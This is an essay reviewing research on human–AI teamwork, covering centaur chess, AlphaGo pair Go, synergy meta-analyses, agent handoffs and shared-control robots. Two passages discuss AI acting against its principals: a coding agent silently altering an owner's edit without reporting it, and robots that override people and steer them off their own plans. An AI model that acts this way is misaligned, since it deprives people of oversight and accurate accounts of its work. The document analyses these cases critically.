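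Humans still have some room for choice. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes picking an opening for a game in a world final because his opponent had answered it inaccurately before and because it let him manoeuvre for a long time while the pawns stayed fixed. An engine that assumes perfect replies would ignore the opponent's record. Edwards, who went on to become world champion, nevertheless writes that the new engines have changed everything.

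Organizers are trying to make differences between players visible again. ChessBase's *Not all draws are the same* discusses a scoring system that divides four points between the players. As a reader explains it there, a player with more material at the end of a drawn game gets three points and the opponent gets one, while each player gets two for an even draw. Grandmaster Karsten Müller replied that he expected fewer even draws than in top correspondence chess today.

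Another approach is to start games from unbalanced openings, as engine championships do. A participant in Uski's forum thread *ICCF tries to value draws* points to an ICCF tournament that does this. Either change could reveal whether some centaurs are better than others, but measuring what the human adds would also require engines competing without a human. No tournament in 2025 or 2026 seems to have matched centaurs against engines playing alone.

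Newcomers keep joining despite the lack of wins. According to Tani, 221 players entered the preliminary round of the world championship in 2026, up from 180 in 2025.

### A simulated centaur

Tournament records can't separate the human's contribution from the computer's, so Shoresh and Loewenstein simulated a centaur. They reasoned that a centaur player has to form an opinion about the best move and judge when to trust that opinion over the program's, and they gave these two jobs to different programs. Maia, the imitation of human players, and Leela, the self-play engine, each proposed a move. When the moves differed, a "manager" chose between them.

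This team uses alternating control, unlike a real centaur. Whenever its members disagree on a move, a manager decides whose move to play. There is no penalty for switching between them, so the manager can do it any number of times.

The researchers used a version of Maia that imitates players rated 1900 and a weak version of Leela of about the same strength. Neither searched ahead. The opponent was the engine Stockfish, limited to a very shallow search. Each team played 1,000 games, one with each colour from each of 500 opening positions. As before, a draw counts as half a win.

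| Who chooses the moves | Score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.3515 |
| Maia alone | 0.3995 |
| Team with a chess expert as manager, shallow search | 0.4775 |
| Team with a chess expert as manager, best result at any depth | 0.501 |
| Team with a manager trained on the team's results | 0.5435 |
| Team with an oracle as manager | 0.799 |

Choosing at random between the two proposals gave a score between those of Maia and Leela alone, while all the other managers achieved synergy. Mixing two styles of play therefore didn't help in itself, and the gains came from choosing well.

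The expert was a newer version of Stockfish. It evaluated both proposed moves and picked the one it rated higher:

choice = whichever of Maia's and Leela's moves has the higher Q_expert

Playing its own moves at its deepest setting, this engine would have scored 0.942 against the same opponent, but as a manager it never got the team above 0.501. Searching more deeply added at most 0.0235 to the score, which is small enough to be partly luck.

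The expert did so poorly because Q_expert is a solo value, calculated as if the expert would make every later move, when Maia and Leela will make them. A deeper search makes this worse in one respect, because the expert then relies on continuations even further from what its team would play. Shoresh and Loewenstein compare this to the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of experts to overestimate what others know.

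The expert was also limited to the two moves on offer, both of which could be bad, but this can't be the main reason because the oracle had the same limit and scored 0.799.

The trained manager learned from results much closer to the team value. Whenever Maia and Leela disagreed in a practice game, the researchers played the game out twice, once after each proposed move, with the current manager choosing between Maia and Leela until the end. The results showed whose move had been better for this particular team. The researchers used them to train the next version of the manager, then repeated the process with that version.

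This manager saw only the position, not the proposed moves, and had to predict which player to trust there. Nobody taught it chess, yet it scored significantly higher than the expert. Shoresh and Loewenstein take this as a first indication that knowing the players matters more than knowing the game. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the trained manager had practised against the same opponent, so some of its advantage may come from knowing that opponent's habits.

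The researchers then looked inside the trained manager. It paid more attention to pieces than to empty squares, especially to pieces under attack, so it had learned some chess. But it paid no special attention to the moves that Maia and Leela would propose. It seems to have estimated the players' general strengths in a type of position without predicting their moves.

Those strengths don't reduce to a simple rule. On average, the team was 5.5 points of material ahead (a pawn is worth one point) when the manager chose Maia and 1.0 point ahead when it chose Leela, but the two groups of positions overlapped heavily. A large network given only familiar features, such as material and the number of legal moves, still reached a score of 0.47. A simple weighted sum of the same features did not help at all, because it always chose the same player. The old advice to leave calculation to the machine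 and pawn structure to the human therefore no longer seems enough.

The oracle had an exact copy of the opponent. At each disagreement, it played the game to the end from each proposed move, with the stronger team member making all the later moves for its side, and chose the move with the better result. Shoresh and Loewenstein describe its score as a lower bound on what a perfect manager with this information could achieve. No real manager can know every reply in advance, so part of the gap between 0.5435 and 0.799 must be impossible to close, however well a manager knows its teammates.

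### Why unequal teams gain less

A club player and a modern engine are much further apart in strength than these two. Shoresh and Loewenstein paired the same Maia with three increasingly strong versions of Leela, and strengthened the opponent each time so that Leela alone always scored about 0.5. In the least unequal of these teams, both the expert and the trained manager still did better than Leela alone, and the expert now did better than the trained manager. In the two more unequal teams, only the oracle did better than Leela alone.

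The reversal in ranking between the expert and the trained manager fits the explanation above. When Leela is strong, the assumption that a strong player will continue is less wrong, and the expert also benefits from seeing the proposed moves.

Shoresh and Loewenstein attribute the disappearing gains to how rarely the weaker player is worth trusting. The oracle seldom chose the weaker player but gained a lot when it did. These decisions are hard to find because they are so rare that even a fairly accurate manager will choose the weaker player wrongly more often than correctly.

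Suppose Maia and Leela disagree 1,000 times and Maia's move is better in only 20 cases. A manager that recognizes 80% of these cases correctly picks Maia's move 16 times. If it also picks Maia's move in 10% of the other 980 cases, it makes 98 errors. If each correct pick gains 0.05 points compared with Leela's move and each error loses 0.02, the manager gains 0.8 points and loses 1.96, so the team would do better to follow Leela every time. If Maia and Leela were evenly matched and Maia's move were better in 500 cases, the same manager would gain 20 points and lose 1.

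This suggests why human contributions could disappear from centaur chess results while people still have good ideas. Centaur players today may occasionally see something the engine misses, but acting on every such impression would hurt their results more than it helped. The simulation can't confirm this for people, because Maia couldn't discuss a move with Leela or ask for a deeper search, which real centaur players did all the time.

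Shoresh and Loewenstein also doubt that someone who knows no chess could succeed as a centaur, since even the trained manager had to learn a little about the game. This is compatible with what Krakowski and colleagues found, that a high ranking isn't necessary, because everyone in their comparison had at least played in ordinary tournaments.

### The pair Go game in Wuzhen

Pair Go with an AI has a much shorter record, and its best-known game took place on 26 May 2017 in Wuzhen, China. That week, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the world's top player, Ke Jie, three games to none. Between the second and third games, two Chinese professionals played pair Go, each partnered with a copy of AlphaGo. Gu Li, an eight-time world champion, and his partner played black, and Lian Xiao and his partner played white. In its announcement, Google DeepMind described the format as taking the idea of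 "learning together" literally.

The game became difficult after about 20 minutes. CGTN's *What happens when AlphaGo becomes a human Go player's teammate?* (2017) reports that both copies of AlphaGo began to make moves that went against all tradition. After about 30 stones, Gu and Lian hesitated for long periods, and play slowed to about a tenth of its earlier speed. The partners weren't allowed to discuss their plans, so neither professional could ask what a move was for. Lian used up his hour of thinking time and then had to make every move within a minute.

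The American Go Association's *AlphaGo Pair and Team Go wrap up* (2017), adapted from DeepMind's own report, gives a more positive account, describing the partners as agreeing with each other's moves, with an occasional surprise. Both accounts may be true, since a player can accept that a move is good without knowing how to continue from it. The time Lian spent suggests that continuing was hard even for one of the best players in China.

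Lian eventually found a weakness in Black's position on the left side, and he and his AlphaGo won when Black resigned after move 220. The Chinese sports press reported that Black's AlphaGo had already tried to resign after move 198, but Gu refused. The accounts by CGTN and the American Go Association do not mention this, and neither does the International Go Federation's *Go summit in Wuzhen to keep going*, which confirms only that the game ended by resignation.

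The order of play is at least consistent with it. The players moved in the order Gu, Lian, Black's AlphaGo, White's AlphaGo, so move 199 belonged to Black's AlphaGo, which would have been the one to resign then. Move 221 would have been Gu's, and CGTN describes Gu as the one who gave up.

If the story is true, Gu had good reason to play on. AlphaGo had learned to evaluate positions largely from games against itself. If it used the same evaluation in Wuzhen, its estimate of Black's chances assumed that AlphaGo would make all the remaining moves for both sides. But Lian would make half of White's moves, with a minute for each, and a human under time pressure might lose a lead that AlphaGo would keep. Gu might have made mistakes too. A program that relies on the solo value can therefore misjudge when to resign, as well as which move to play.

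Resigning also differs from other moves because it takes away all of the partner's remaining turns, while playing on in a lost position wastes only time. For this reason alone, it seems sensible to require both partners to agree before the pair resigns.

Little can be concluded from the result. Both sides had the same program, so the game compared the two professionals, but the move order made that comparison unfair. White's AlphaGo always moved directly before Gu, while Black's AlphaGo moved directly before White's AlphaGo, so only Gu had to reply immediately to an opposing AlphaGo move. Expector, the chess agent of Hamade and colleagues, gained much of its advantage at such moments. AlphaGo wasn't built to set traps for people, but its unusual moves may have had a similar effect.

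There was also no comparison game in which the partners were two copies of AlphaGo or two professionals. The game can't show whether AlphaGo made any allowance for its partner, or whether a version that did would have been better to play with. Nobody seems to have followed it with a series of human–AI pair games large enough to answer these questions.

### How often a team beats its best member

Outside board games, there are enough controlled experiments to say how often synergy occurs. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers in which people worked with generative AI. They expressed each result as a standardized difference:

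g = (team's average − average of the comparison group) / standard deviation

The published version adds a small correction for experiments with few participants. Compared with people working alone, teams had a g of 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). If results follow a bell curve, an average team did better than about 70% of people working alone.

On average, however, the teams did worse than the better of the two partners working alone, with a g of −0.35 and an interval from −0.52 to −0.18. This comparison uses only the 171 results from experiments that also measured the AI alone. When the researchers left out eight unusual experiments of the 54, g was −0.20, still clearly negative.

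Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern in 2024, in a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments. Most of the experiments involved older kinds of AI, such as systems that classify images or predict risks. Teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.23). The two meta-analyses share almost no studies, so more capable AI has not by itself produced synergy.

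Relative skill made a large difference in the 2024 data. As *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarizes them, teams did better than their better partner when that partner was the human (g = +0.46), and worse when it was the AI (g = −0.54). The 2026 analysis found that people benefited more from working with an AI that was better than they were. The two findings are compatible because the 2024 figures compare the team with its better partner, while the 2026 finding concerns how much the person gained.

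Suppose a person alone scores 50, an AI alone scores 80, and together they score 70. The person has gained 20 points from the AI, but the team does 10 points worse than the AI alone. If the person instead scores 80, the AI 50, and the team 84, the person has gained only 4 points, but the team has achieved synergy because it outscores both members working alone. When the AI is strong, a team has much more room to improve on the person's score than on the AI's.

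When the person is the better partner, comparing the team with the person is the same as comparing it with its best member. The 2026 analysis did not find that teams had a wide advantage over people alone in these cases, so the synergy of +0.46 in the earlier data may not carry over to generative AI.

Results varied widely across the experiments behind these averages. In the 2026 data, teams did better on both comparisons when the human and the AI divided the work, for example by handling different subtasks. This is encouraging for alternating control, but Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways. The comparison with the better partner is also slightly unfair to teams, because when a human and an AI are about equally good, the one that scores higher has probably been a little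 lucky.

AI agents did nearly all of the work for the 2026 meta-analysis. They screened 15,495 records, decided which papers to include and extracted the numbers. An AI from a different developer reviewed random samples of 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions about abstracts and 83% of the decisions about full papers, and it found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers also checked samples of the same size themselves, but consider these checks too small to show how accurate the process is.

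People in these experiments also rarely get a chance to learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 studies behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most did not let participants learn from their results. Synergy tended to be higher in the studies that told people how their decisions had turned out, although the evidence is tentative. AI explanations were associated with positive synergy when people also got this feedback, and with negative synergy when they didn't.

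A person who never sees the outcome can judge an explanation only by how convincing it sounds. Centaur players had much better conditions for learning because they saw how every game ended and could use the same programs for years. Shoresh and Loewenstein's trained manager also learned from the results of its team's games, while their expert, which knew far more chess, could not.

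## Passing work between people and language-model agents

The two professionals who played pair Go with AlphaGo didn't know what its moves were for, but they could see the whole board. Someone who takes over from a coding agent may find changes in twenty files, and the files don't show which fixes the agent tried and abandoned, which tests it ran, or why it chose this design. The agent's turn also consists of many actions instead of one move. An early mistake can spread before the person takes over, so the person may want to step in halfway through.

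Hour-long turns are still rare. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which programmers worked with coding agents. With Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, the median turn lasted about 20 seconds, and one turn in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more.

### What the next worker needs to know

The best evidence on what gets lost in a handoff comes from experiments in which one language model takes over from another, with no human participants.

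In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted a coding agent at set points in 75 software tasks, for example just after its first edit, and had another agent finish the work. Every successor got the original task and the same half-finished files. Some got nothing else, while others also got the first agent's full log, a free-form summary, or a structured note with fields for changed files, test results and remaining doubts. The table shows how many projects passed the official tests and the median number of actions and tool outputs the successor needed.

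| What the successor received | Qwen as successor | Devstral as successor |
|---|---|---|
| Files only | 46.4%, 99 events | 34.3%, 175 events |
| Files and full log | 52.5%, 41 events | 49.2%, 73 events |
| Files and summary | 51.4%, 53 events | 43.6%, 123 events |
| Files and structured note | 50.8%, 55 events | 44.8%, 125 events |

Devstral's success rate on the same half-finished projects was 34% or 49%, depending on whether it could read the log. In the team-value formula from the first section, the state that a partner inherits therefore has to include what the partner knows.

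These success rates overstate how well the successors did. Of the 181 interrupted projects, 61 already passed the tests, so the successor only had to avoid breaking them. Another 110 needed more work. Successors that received only the files finished 14% to 24% of those, depending on the model, and the best kind of handoff raised this to 24% to 28%.

Handing over only the files worked worst when the first agent had started to fix a failed test. The files didn't show the next agent what had failed or which edit was supposed to help. An agent has much the same problem when a person changes a few files and tells it to carry on.

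### Notes written from notes

The full log is often too long to pass on. In KC and Budathoki's experiment, the median length of a successor's first prompt was 87,000 characters with the log and about 10,000 with either kind of note. Long-running agents therefore often replace their history with a summary, and later summarize that summary together with what has happened since.

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small text games with hidden rules to measure what is lost when work is handed over. One game shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps, but not the rules. Two of the lamps display the settings the dials need. One button starts a timed operation. The other completes it, but only if the dials match those settings and the player has made one further move after starting it. A player who doesn't complete the operation within three moves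 loses.

One study compared a single agent that played a game eight times and kept its whole history with a chain of eight agents that played once each, each leaving the next a note of at most 300 characters. The starting situation changed every time, so a note was useful only if it contained rules that always held. Over the last four attempts, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 4.57 points out of 5 with its own memory and 4.12 in the chain. It scored 2.21 with no information. All six models in the study did worse in the chain. For four of them, including GPT-6 Astra, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as a single agent on its fourth attempt.

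The notes were long enough to hold the rules. Every game came with a reference note that stated all its rules within 300 characters, and GPT-6 Astra scored 4.99 when it had that note. To find out what else went wrong, Liu changed what the agents and the note writers could read. These are the scores of a related model, GPT-6.1 Sol, on the ten games where its chain lost the most:

| What each new attempt starts from | Average score |
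|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one attempt | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length based on the record of all attempts | 3.47 |
| The record of all attempts, with no note | 4.29 |
| The same agent's own memory | 4.24 |

The last two rows are practically equal, so changing agents did no harm when the new agent could read the full record. Most of the loss came from basing each note on the one before. Some rules become clear only after several attempts, and an agent that has seen one attempt doesn't know which of its observations will matter. It therefore leaves out of its note observations that the next agent would need to compare with its own.

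Better instructions to the writer hardly helped. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.57 when Liu asked for a list of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open. Allowing 1,500 characters instead of 300 raised the score to 3.83, probably because longer notes have room for observations that nobody understands yet. Liu recommends keeping the full record and writing every new summary from it.

People may lose less. Liu cites an earlier experiment in which chains of people passed on advice about unfamiliar video games and learned about as fast as individuals who kept playing. But those players could also pass on a route through the game, which would have been useless in Liu's games.

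### Which partner should start

When a strong and a weak model share a job, it matters which one goes first. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) gave two models copies of the same maze, each with a different half of the squares hidden. The models wrote to each other in turn and had to agree on every step. A score of 1 meant reaching the goal, with partial credit for getting closer. OpenAI's o3 and the much weaker GPT-4.1 mini averaged 0.77 when o3 wrote first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did.

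The researchers then let o3 join for only part of the conversation between two weak models. One opening message from o3 improved the result substantially, although o3 had seen only half of the maze and couldn't have solved it. The longer the weak models had already been talking, the less it helped to bring in o3.

The opening message is so valuable because it settles what the later messages mean. In one failed attempt, the first model used (1,2) for row 1, column 2, and the second read it as column 1, row 2. When o3 wrote first, it spelled out its coordinate system and asked for the information it lacked, but when it wrote second, it partly imitated its partner's vaguer style and planned only the next few steps. People usually write the first message to an AI, so a strong AI often joins a conversation that its weaker partner has already shaped.

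*The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found similar losses across 32 tasks that the models could mostly solve alone. In failed conversations, models made up facts more often, and less often asked their partner for missing information or checked its answer. Telling the models to avoid these habits closed a substantial part of the gap, which means much of the problem was how they talked to each other rather than how well they reasoned.

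In longer jobs, the first worker leaves files as well as words. *AgentBaton* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) had one model start a programming task and another finish it. The second model received the files and the first model's history, which was either placed directly in its context (the text a model processes as it works) or supplied as a searchable log file. The table shows success rates on difficult software tasks for the strong model Kimi K3 and the weak model Qwen 3.8 27B. Working alone, Kimi solved 73.5% of these tasks and Qwen 29.2%.

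| Order and time of handoff | History in context | History in a log file |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen first, Kimi after 30% of the work | 47.8% | 62.0% |
| Qwen first, Kimi after 75% | 37.2% | 50.4% |
| Kimi first, Qwen after 30% | 69.9% | 56.6% |
| Kimi first, Qwen after 75% | 76.1% | 76.1% |

The log file was better than having the full history in context when work passed to the stronger model. A likely reason, which Li and colleagues raise, is that a model that reads its predecessor's whole history may adopt the predecessor's mistaken assumptions. When work passed to the weaker model, having the history in context was usually better, presumably because the strong model's reasoning is worth following. The exception was GPT-5.6 Sol, which doesn't reveal its full reasoning. When it handed work to Qwen, the log file was better in three of four comparisons.

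Kimi did considerably worse after taking over from Qwen than it did alone, even with the log file. A strong partner can therefore be better off starting over than continuing a weaker partner's work. But GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well either way, solving 68.1% alone and between 67% and 71% when it took over Qwen's work with a log file.

Li and colleagues also looked for when the weaker model could take over. It tended to succeed once a working draft existed, tests had shown what was wrong, and the remaining problem was narrow. In one task, which involved fitting curves to laboratory measurements, Qwen succeeded only if it took over after GPT-5.6 Sol had worked out how to convert the horizontal axis.

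Strong models were bad at recognizing this moment themselves. When told to hand over once the work was ready, Kimi never did so in 113 tasks, another strong model did so in six, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in all 113 but saved less than a third of the cost. Li and colleagues therefore trained a small separate model to decide when to hand over. Using it cut costs by 65.9% on average, counting Qwen as free because it can run on a local computer. In 12 of 22 combinations of models and tasks, accuracy improved or fell by less than 5% of its original value.

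### Sharing a browser or a document

A person working alongside an agent can often step in before the agent finishes its turn. *CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser extension in which the agent shows its next action, such as a click, for up to five seconds and then carries it out unless the user objects. The user can reject the action, take over for as many steps as they like, and then hand control back to the agent, which sees what they did in the meantime.

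Three of the researchers tried it on 27 web tasks, using either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as the agent.

| Who did the tasks | Success | Human steps per task | Agent steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 0 | 5.48 |
| Llama alone | 4% | 0 | 7.00 |
| Person alone | 89% | 9.93 | 0 |
| Person and GPT-4o | 95% | 1.14 | 6.36 |
| Person and Llama | 81% | 4.15 | 4.77 |

With GPT-4o, people did only 15.2% of the steps, and the team completed slightly more tasks than a person alone. The difference was fewer than two tasks out of 27, and the people were experts on the system they were testing. The reduction in human work is much larger and easier to believe. With Llama, people did almost half of the steps and succeeded less often than they did alone, so being able to overrule a weak model did not fully prevent it from hurting their results.

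Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, gave the same tool to 20 outside users, who each did ten set tasks and ten of their own. The users themselves did an average of 1.6 of the 8.7 steps in a set task and 0.9 of the 7.0 steps in one of their own. The paper's total for human steps is about three times what these averages imply, so the true share may be higher. Users stepped in to correct errors, to handle pages that the agent couldn't operate, and to add preferences they hadn't mentioned, such as a brand of toothpaste.

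The users fell into four groups by how they used control. The first group stepped in early, made a short correction and gave control back. The second waited until late in the task and finished it themselves. The third took control often and alternated with the agent, and the fourth hardly ever stepped in. An agent may not get another turn after someone in the second group takes control, so it should prepare its work differently for them.

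Huq and colleagues also trained models to predict when a user would step in. The best one was correct on 85.3% of steps, the same score as a model that always predicts no intervention, though it did catch some interventions. An agent that asked for input at the predicted moments got ratings 36.8% higher than the original tool. Sixteen people rated it, but 12 of them had never used the original, so differences between the two groups may explain part of the improvement.

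In Shao, Samuel and colleagues' *Collaborative Gym* (2024), a person and an agent share a document, and either can edit it or send messages without waiting for the other. Ninety-nine people completed 150 sessions with a GPT-4o agent, planning trips, analysing data or writing related-work sections for papers. Users preferred the joint result to an autonomous agent's in 86% of trip-planning sessions, 74% of data-analysis sessions and 66% of writing sessions. This isn't surprising, because users could tell the agent what they wanted along the way. The study didn't measure how well they would have done without an agent.

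Direct edits made up between 21% and 32% of users' actions, and the rest were mostly messages to the agent. The share of direct edits was highest for the writing task, where many users had firm opinions about how to arrange the papers. Communication failures, such as an agent continuing to work without reporting its progress, occurred in 65% of sessions.

Shao and colleagues also tested strict alternation on two tasks, with 20 professionals for each. The person couldn't do anything during the agent's turn, so a long turn would leave them idle. In both tasks, 70% of the professionals preferred the version without fixed turns, although the quality of the results was nearly the same.

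A shared plan can reduce how much the person and the agent have to explain at each handoff. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) puts the plan in a document where a researcher and an agent can divide up the steps and carry them out. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), the user edits and approves the agent's plan before work starts, and can later pause the agent or use its browser directly. The system asks for approval before any action that can't be undone, such as uploading a file. Scrolling never needs approval, and for doubtful cases, such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether to ask. The system's benchmark scores come from runs without a user, so they don't measure how well this division of control works.

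### Approving, interrupting and throwing work away

In everyday programming, people correct agents far more often than they stop them. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. Users corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after 45.7% of turns, based on a language model's classification of their messages. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

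About 59% of the code that agents wrote ended up in the users' saved versions. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) notes that an earlier release of the dataset, with about 6,000 sessions, put the figure at 44%. People deleted about 30% of the agents' code but rewrote only about 3% by hand. When an agent's work was poor, they usually discarded it or told the agent to try again. All of these programmers had chosen to publish their sessions, so they may not be typical.

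Anthropic has studied how people's supervision of Claude Code changes with experience. New users let it act without asking for permission in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder. According to a summary of the study on jc-aiwiki, the share exceeds 40% among people with 750 or more sessions, and interruptions rise from 5% of turns to about 9%. Both can rise together because someone who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing, and so has less need to interrupt. Experienced users seem to watch the agent and step in when needed instead of checking each action in advance.

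People also check actions less carefully when they have to approve them repeatedly. Claude Code normally asks before it runs a command or changes a file, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention. These prompts may also come at the wrong moments. The developers surveyed in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) intervened mainly because the agent had strayed from what they wanted, and less often because it was about to change files. Among those who had intervened over a misunderstood task, 66% wanted the agent to check with them when instructions were ambiguous.

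### A poor edit between two agent turns

Suppose a coding agent has built an online shop. Between two of its turns, the owner gives customers a 10% discount by editing the function that calculates an order's total. The checkout now works as intended, but the refund page uses the same function, so customers who return orders placed before the discount get 10% too little. The agent's next job is to add gift cards, which also depend on the total.

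The agent could build on the edit and add the gift cards. It could move the discount to the checkout, where it belongs, with or without telling the owner. Or it could restore the old function, which would remove the discount, and explain why.

The best choice depends on what each outcome costs the owner. The following figures are illustrative:

- There is a 90% chance that the lower refunds are a mistake and a 10% chance that the owner wants them, perhaps as a fee for returns.
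- An error that nobody notices until later costs an hour.
- Reading a notice takes two minutes, undoing an unwanted change takes five, and redoing a lost edit takes 15.
- After a silent fix, there is a 30% chance that the owner finds the discount missing from the function and puts it back. Customers then get it twice and pay 81% of the price instead of 90%, which also takes an hour to sort out.

| The agent's response | Expected cost to the owner, in minutes |
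|---|---|
| Build on the edit | 0.9 × 60 = 54 |
| Fix it and tell the owner | 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.5 |
| Fix it silently | 0.9 × 0.3 × 60 + 0.1 × 60 = 22.2 |
| Revert it and explain | 2 + 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 5 = 16 |

Both fixes make the same change to the code. The silent one does almost nine times as much harm because the owner's next edit will rely on a false idea of how the program works. The owner also has no chance to object if the agent has misunderstood the purpose of the edit.

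Even if the owner reads only half of the agent's notices, fixing the edit with a notice takes about 12 minutes on average, still the least of any option. But if an unnoticed error wastes less than about seven minutes, a silent fix takes less time, so an agent can correct a typo in a comment without reporting it.

Reverting makes more sense when the edit is large. The figures are for a case where the agent can easily separate the discount from the mistake. If the owner had rewritten half of the shop, the agent might do better to start from its own last version, just as Kimi would often have done better without Qwen's work. The agent could save the owner's version separately and use it as a guide to what the owner wanted.

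The explanation also has to reach whoever works on the code next, possibly another agent or the same one after it has summarized its history. If the summary leaves out why the discount is in the checkout, a later agent may move it back into the shared function and cause the refund error again. A short comment beside the code would prevent this, because the owner and every later agent will see it when they open the file.

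## How people change when an AI adapts to, repairs or overrides them

Most of the methods so far treat the human's behavior as fixed. Expector models its partner as the same Maia all game, and Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues assume that switching control doesn't change how anyone drives. But people may change their plans or push back harder if the AI keeps resisting them, and they may get out of practice if it does most of the work.

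### Insisting or giving way

*Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) models a person who may change plans. In its example, a person and a robot carry a table out of a room. The robot does better facing the door, because its sensor can then see the doorway. The person doesn't know this and may start turning the table the other way. If the two turn in opposite directions, the table doesn't move.

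Each way of doing the task is a "mode". The person judges from the last few moves which mode the robot is following, and switches to it at the next step with a certain probability, called their adaptability. Someone with an adaptability of 0 never switches, and someone with an adaptability of 1 switches at once. The robot starts with a probability for each of five possible values and updates them whenever it insists on its own mode and the person refuses to follow:

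P(adaptability | refusal) ∝ (1 − adaptability) · P(adaptability)

A robot arm can override the person in every disagreement, because the joystick only sends requests and the robot makes all the movements. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) point out that a robot built only to maximize the task result would ignore the joystick. They therefore penalize the robot for each step on which it seems to be following a different mode from the person's. In their experiment, the better goal was worth 11 points, the person's preferred goal was worth 10, and each step of open disagreement subtracted 0.32 points.

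Suppose ten steps remain and the robot assigns equal probability to all five adaptability values. The average adaptability is 0.5, so insisting for one step loses 0.32 points and has a 50% chance of gaining the extra point. The expected net gain is 0.18 points, so the robot insists. The table shows the robot's updated probabilities after the person responds.

| Adaptability | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | Average |
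|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.50 |
| After a refusal | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0.25 |
| After a switch | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 0.75 |

If the person refuses, insisting for a second step is worth 0.25 − 0.32 = −0.07, so the robot gives way and helps with the person's goal. If the person switches, the two carry on to the better goal. (The full method also allows for uncertainty about which goal the person has in mind, and plans over the whole remaining task.)

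The robot doesn't always give way to a stubborn person, though. If the better goal is only three steps away, the robot loses at most 0.96 points by insisting and gains 1, so it should override even someone who will never switch. The robot also overrode some stubborn users in the simulations. They began by steering straight ahead, which fitted both goals. By the time the robot had worked out that they wouldn't adapt, it was already close to the better goal, and it kept going.

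### Whether people follow

To test the model, Nikolaidis and colleagues had 69 people carry the table online, by clicking buttons and watching videos of the robot. All had initially preferred the arrangement that was worse for the robot. With the adaptive robot, 57% ended up using the robot's arrangement, compared with 26% with a robot that had learned their preference by swapping roles with them. A third robot never gave way, so everyone had to follow it. People rated it less trustworthy than the adaptive robot, though the difference was barely significant and their satisfaction did not differ.

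In the robot-arm study by Nikolaidis and colleagues, 51 people used a joystick to clear two bottles off a table. On the last of three attempts, nine of the 16 people with the adaptive robot went for the robot's choice of bottle instead of their own first choice. With an obedient robot, 15 of 17 took their own choice every time. People trusted the adaptive robot more than one that ignored the joystick, and there was no significant difference in trust between the adaptive robot and the obedient one.

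The groups in that comparison were too small to show that the adaptive and obedient robots were equally trusted. The researchers had also warned the people in these two groups that the robot had "a mind of its own", but apparently hadn't warned the people whose robot ignored them. Those people may have been more annoyed because they didn't expect to be ignored.

The researchers also defined the "better" bottle as whichever one the person had not chosen, and always assigned that bottle to the robot. The experiment therefore shows that a robot can lead people away from their own plan while keeping their trust. A robot that is wrong about which plan is better could presumably do the same.

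### Learning that the robot will give in

In the model, a person's adaptability stays the same throughout a task. Nikolaidis and colleagues expected it to rise over repeated tasks, because people who saw the robot give way would trust it more and then be more willing to follow it. They had 43 people carry the table in two rounds, with the robot starting afresh in the second. Those who had refused to adapt in the first round did come to trust the robot more, but they also became more confident that their own way worked, and only 13% of them switched in the second round.

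In another experiment, 58 people first carried the table and then met the robot in a hallway, where one of them had to move aside. Of those who had insisted on their own way with the table, 79% insisted again in the hallway, compared with half of those who had adapted. Behaviour in the first task explained only about 12% of the variation in the second, and some of that link must reflect lasting differences between people. But people's comments suggest they had also learned something about the robot. One wrote, "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground."

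Giving way can therefore keep a person's trust but still make them less likely to follow the robot next time. The robot's calculation leaves this out because it covers only the current task. Suppose that giving way now makes the person five percentage points less likely to follow the robot in each of ten later tasks. If following is worth one point each time, giving way loses half a point that the calculation omits, and insisting for a second step in the earlier example would have been worthwhile. An explanation might avoid this problem, since the people in these experiments saw the robot turn the table but never heard that it needed to see the door.

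### Choosing control over better results

Some people turn down more help even when they know it would improve their results. Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016), in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, let 17 people, four of whom had spinal cord injuries, choose how much a robot arm helped them. The arm moves in six dimensions, but the joystick controls only two or three at a time, so users have to keep switching control modes. After trying the minimum and maximum settings, participants asked for "more" or "less" help until they were satisfied.

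Each person did this for two tasks, making 34 rounds. In seven of them, the person was slower with their chosen setting than with maximum help, by at least one standard error. In 14, they switched modes more often than with maximum help. Gopinath and colleagues conclude that people were not just minimizing time or effort. The seven slow rounds are weak evidence of this, because each setting got only about three trials. Even if the two settings were equally fast, five or more rounds would pass that threshold by chance.

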